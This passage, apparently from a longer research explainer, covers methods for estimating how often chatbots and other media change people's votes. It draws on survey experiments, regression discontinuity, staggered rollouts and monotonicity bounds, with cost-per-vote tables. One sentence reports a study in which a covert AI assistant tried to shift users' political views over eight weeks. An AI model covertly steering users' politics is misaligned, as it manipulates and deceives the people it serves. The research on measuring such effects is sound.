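*r* = *sm* + *f*(1 − *m*).

If 10% of users say a chatbot changed their vote, the true share could be zero, if all of them are mistaken, or 20%, if half of the users whose votes it changed are unaware of it.

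An experiment with a placebo conversation could help estimate *f*, because someone who says a conversation about recycling changed her vote on rent control is almost certainly mistaken. The experiment would also estimate *m*, so researchers could solve for *s* and use the results to correct later surveys. They would have to assume that people misjudge themselves equally often after a neutral conversation, after a persuasive one and in ordinary use.

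It is hard to find poll figures on how many people say a chatbot changed their vote. The polls described above report on use, plans and comfort instead.

### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign has to get people to open its chatbot before the chatbot can persuade them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what this would cost. They measured the effect of a conversation in survey experiments, then tested how much they had to spend to get people to talk.

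In the first experiment, 5,198 people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks, although a third of participants did not answer the later survey. If neither turned anyone against the policy (monotone response), these are the mobilised shares. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, three issues and a newer model, found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

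Chen and colleagues then recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and worked out what it would cost on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They counted a conversation if the person typed at least one message. To get the cost per vote, they divided the cost per conversation by 0.05, the effect after five weeks:

| How people were recruited | Conversations in the test | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
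|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | none needed | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI model cost only about 5 cents per conversation in the Meta tests, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce these costs. A more persuasive model would reduce them, and the models Chen and colleagues used date from 2024 and early 2025. The "votes" are survey respondents who supported a policy, and some of them might not vote that way.

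For comparison, Chen and colleagues put the cost per vote of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip at $100. They assumed a price of $50 per thousand viewings, and assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of the effect in real life that it has in a survey, where participants have to pay attention. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners for this percentage. The median answer was 14%, and 1% was the lowest. For the chatbot, however, they assumed that the whole effect would carry over. The comparison depends heavily on these choices:

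| Share of the survey effect that remains in real life | Cost per vote, YouTube advertisement | Cost per vote, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison is between the $100 in the first row and the $48 to $74 in the last. Advertisements become cheaper than even the Prolific conversations if they keep more than about 2% of their survey effect. The chatbot should lose less of its effect than an advertisement does, because someone who types replies is giving it at least some attention, but it would probably still lose some. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey participants may have been easier to persuade than the average American, and found that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta did.

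The size of the experiment needed is a further obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73, or 0.9%, typed at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. In the terms used for nudge experiments, the advertisement is the nudge, 0.9% is the first stage and 5% is the mobilised share among compliers. The assignment effect is the product of the two percentages, about 0.04 percentage points. Researchers would need about 20 million people in each arm to detect an effect that small directly.

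Multiplying separate estimates avoids that problem, but it assumes that people who respond to an advertisement are as persuadable as people who take surveys. The result also applies to a campaign that has to find its audience. An AI company already has an audience, so its main difficulty would be finding occasions to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 40% of the participants with the covert assistant never saw it mention the topic.

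### Cut-off rules

Jun and Lee show how to estimate persuasion rates in three situations where nobody randomises a nudge. Their examples involve television, newspapers, schools and election debates, not AI, so the chatbot applications below are hypothetical.

In the first situation, exposure jumps when some measured quantity, such as distance from a border, passes a cut-off. The key assumption is that people just below the cut-off and people just above it are alike apart from their exposure. If everyone above it is exposed, nobody below it is, and response is monotone, then

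Persuasion rate at the cut-off = (share reaching the outcome just above − share just below) ÷ (1 − share just below).

The result describes only people near the cut-off. If the message backfires for some of them, the formula gives a lower limit.

*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* applies this to the Italian region of Piedmont. Before the 2010 regional elections, western Piedmont had switched to digital television, but the east had not finished switching. Silvio Berlusconi influenced most of the older analogue channels, so digital viewers saw less coverage slanted in his favour. Near the border between the two areas, the share of voters with the target outcome, not voting for his coalition, was 51.6% in the west and 46% in the east, so the persuasion rate is at least 5.6 ÷ 54, or 10.4%.

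The rate could be higher because about 40% of eastern households already had digital television. The vote counts are town totals, so nobody knows how those households voted. In the extreme case, all of their voters rejected Berlusconi's coalition and did so only because of digital television. Only 6% of people would then have rejected it without digital television, and the persuasion rate would be 45.6 ÷ 94, or 48.5%. Sampling error would widen the range of 10.4 to 48.5%.

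A date can also serve as a cut-off. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination, and the same paper examines whether newspapers reacted by printing more anti-vaccine articles. Depending on the statistical method, the ruling added anti-vaccine content to at least 6.3% or at least 14.3% of the articles that would otherwise have had none. The standard errors are 5.2 and 6.8 percentage points, so the first estimate could easily be due to chance and the second is barely statistically significant.

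A chatbot provider could compare how users intended to vote before and after it released a new model. It would need to have surveyed different users each day over that period, and nothing else that affected votes could have happened at the same time. Alternatively, it could open a feature only to accounts created before a certain date. Researchers would then need each account's creation date, its use of the feature and its owner's vote. An age limit of 18 would not work in the United States, because people also gain the right to vote at that age.

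### Staggered rollouts

Governments and companies often introduce things in some places before others. When a message is introduced this way, researchers can compare the change in opinion in places that have it with the change in places still waiting. The key assumption is *parallel trends*, which means that without the message, the share of people reaching the target outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups of places. The method also assumes that people don't react before the message arrives. Under monotone response, it gives the shares of always, never and mobilised types among the people exposed.

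*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* uses a reform of political education in Chinese high schools, which reached different provinces in different years. The data come from a survey of undergraduates at Peking University. The target outcome is trust in the central government at or above the median answer. The paper compares provinces that adopted the new curriculum in 2007 with provinces that waited until 2010. The shares below follow from the differences it reports:

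| Provinces | Students who entered high school in 2006 | Students who entered in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| New curriculum from 2007 | 75% | 79% |
| New curriculum from 2010 | 92% | 81% |

Trust fell by about 11 points in the provinces still waiting for the new curriculum. Under parallel trends, it would have fallen by the same amount in the reforming provinces, from 75 to 64%. Trust there was actually 79%, so the curriculum mobilised about 15% of the students exposed to it. Another 64% were always types and 21% were never types. The persuasion rate among students who would not otherwise have given the trusting answer was 43%, with a 95% interval from 11 to 75%.

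More than two-thirds of the estimated effect comes from the fall in the other provinces, because trust in the reforming provinces rose by less than 5 points. The estimate therefore depends on whether trust would have fallen as far in the reforming provinces without the reform. It also depends on how researchers measure a parallel change. If they assume that the odds of trusting the government would have changed in the same proportion in both groups, instead of assuming a parallel change in the percentage, the mobilised share rises from 15 to 26% and the persuasion rate from 43 to 56%. Researchers can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

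A provider could create the same conditions by introducing an election feature in some states before others, in an order unrelated to politics. Researchers would need to ask the same yes-or-no question in every state before and after each launch, but they would not have to follow the same people. A bigger difficulty is that few residents might use the feature. If 10% of a state's residents used it and it mobilised 10% of them, opinion in the state would move by 1 percentage point. Ordinary differences between states could easily hide a change that small.

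### Assumptions about direction alone

Sometimes researchers have only a comparison between exposed and unexposed people, with no nudge, cut-off or rollout. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, show that they can still calculate an upper limit if they make two assumptions about direction. One is monotone response. The other, *monotone selection*, is that the people who were exposed would have been at least as likely to reach the target outcome as the others if both groups had been exposed, or if neither had. Any bias in the comparison then makes the message look more persuasive than it is. The persuasion rate for the whole population lies between zero and

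(share of exposed people reaching the outcome − share of unexposed people reaching it) ÷ (1 − share of unexposed people reaching it).

Jun and Lee applied this to televised election debates, using surveys that asked people before an election how they intended to vote and afterwards how they had voted. The target outcome is that a person votes the way they said they would. People count as exposed if they answered the first survey on the day of a debate or in the three days after it, and as unexposed if they answered in the three days before it. Monotone response means that a debate may help people decide but does not confuse those who have already decided. Monotone selection is plausible because people who answer later are closer to the election and so more likely to know how they will vote.

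Among 42,136 respondents, about 79.9% of those who answered before a debate later voted as they had said, compared with about 80.6% of those who answered afterwards. The debate therefore led at most 0.7% of people to settle on their eventual vote, or at most 3.4% of those who would not have done so without it. Allowing for sampling error raises the latter limit to 7.9%. The estimated limit was 4.8% for people under 50 and 2.1% for older people.

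These limits are low partly because of how exposure is measured. Someone who answered after a debate counts as exposed even if she didn't watch it, so the rate among actual viewers could be higher. The limits also apply to whether people had settled on a choice, not which candidate they chose.

A chatbot study of this kind would need only a survey asking people whether they had used a chatbot and how they had voted. A provider's logs would make the measure of use more accurate. In the un-nudged arm of the invented rent-control experiment, 55% of users and 37.5% of non-users voted yes. Under the two assumptions, the persuasion rate would be at most 17.5 ÷ 62.5, or 28%, and at most 17.5 ÷ 55, or 32%, of the un-nudged users who voted yes did so because of the chatbot.

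Researchers would have to justify the assumption about selection separately for each ballot measure. The people who returned to *BallotBot* were disproportionately Democrats, so chatbot users might well favour rent control more than other people. On a measure that Republicans favour, the same leaning would make users less likely to vote yes even without the chatbot. The comparison could then understate the chatbot's effect, so it would no longer give an upper limit.

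The assumption also fails in the nudged arm of the invented experiment, where users and non-users were equally likely to vote yes. The method would give an upper limit of zero there, even though the chatbot mobilised 10% of compliers.
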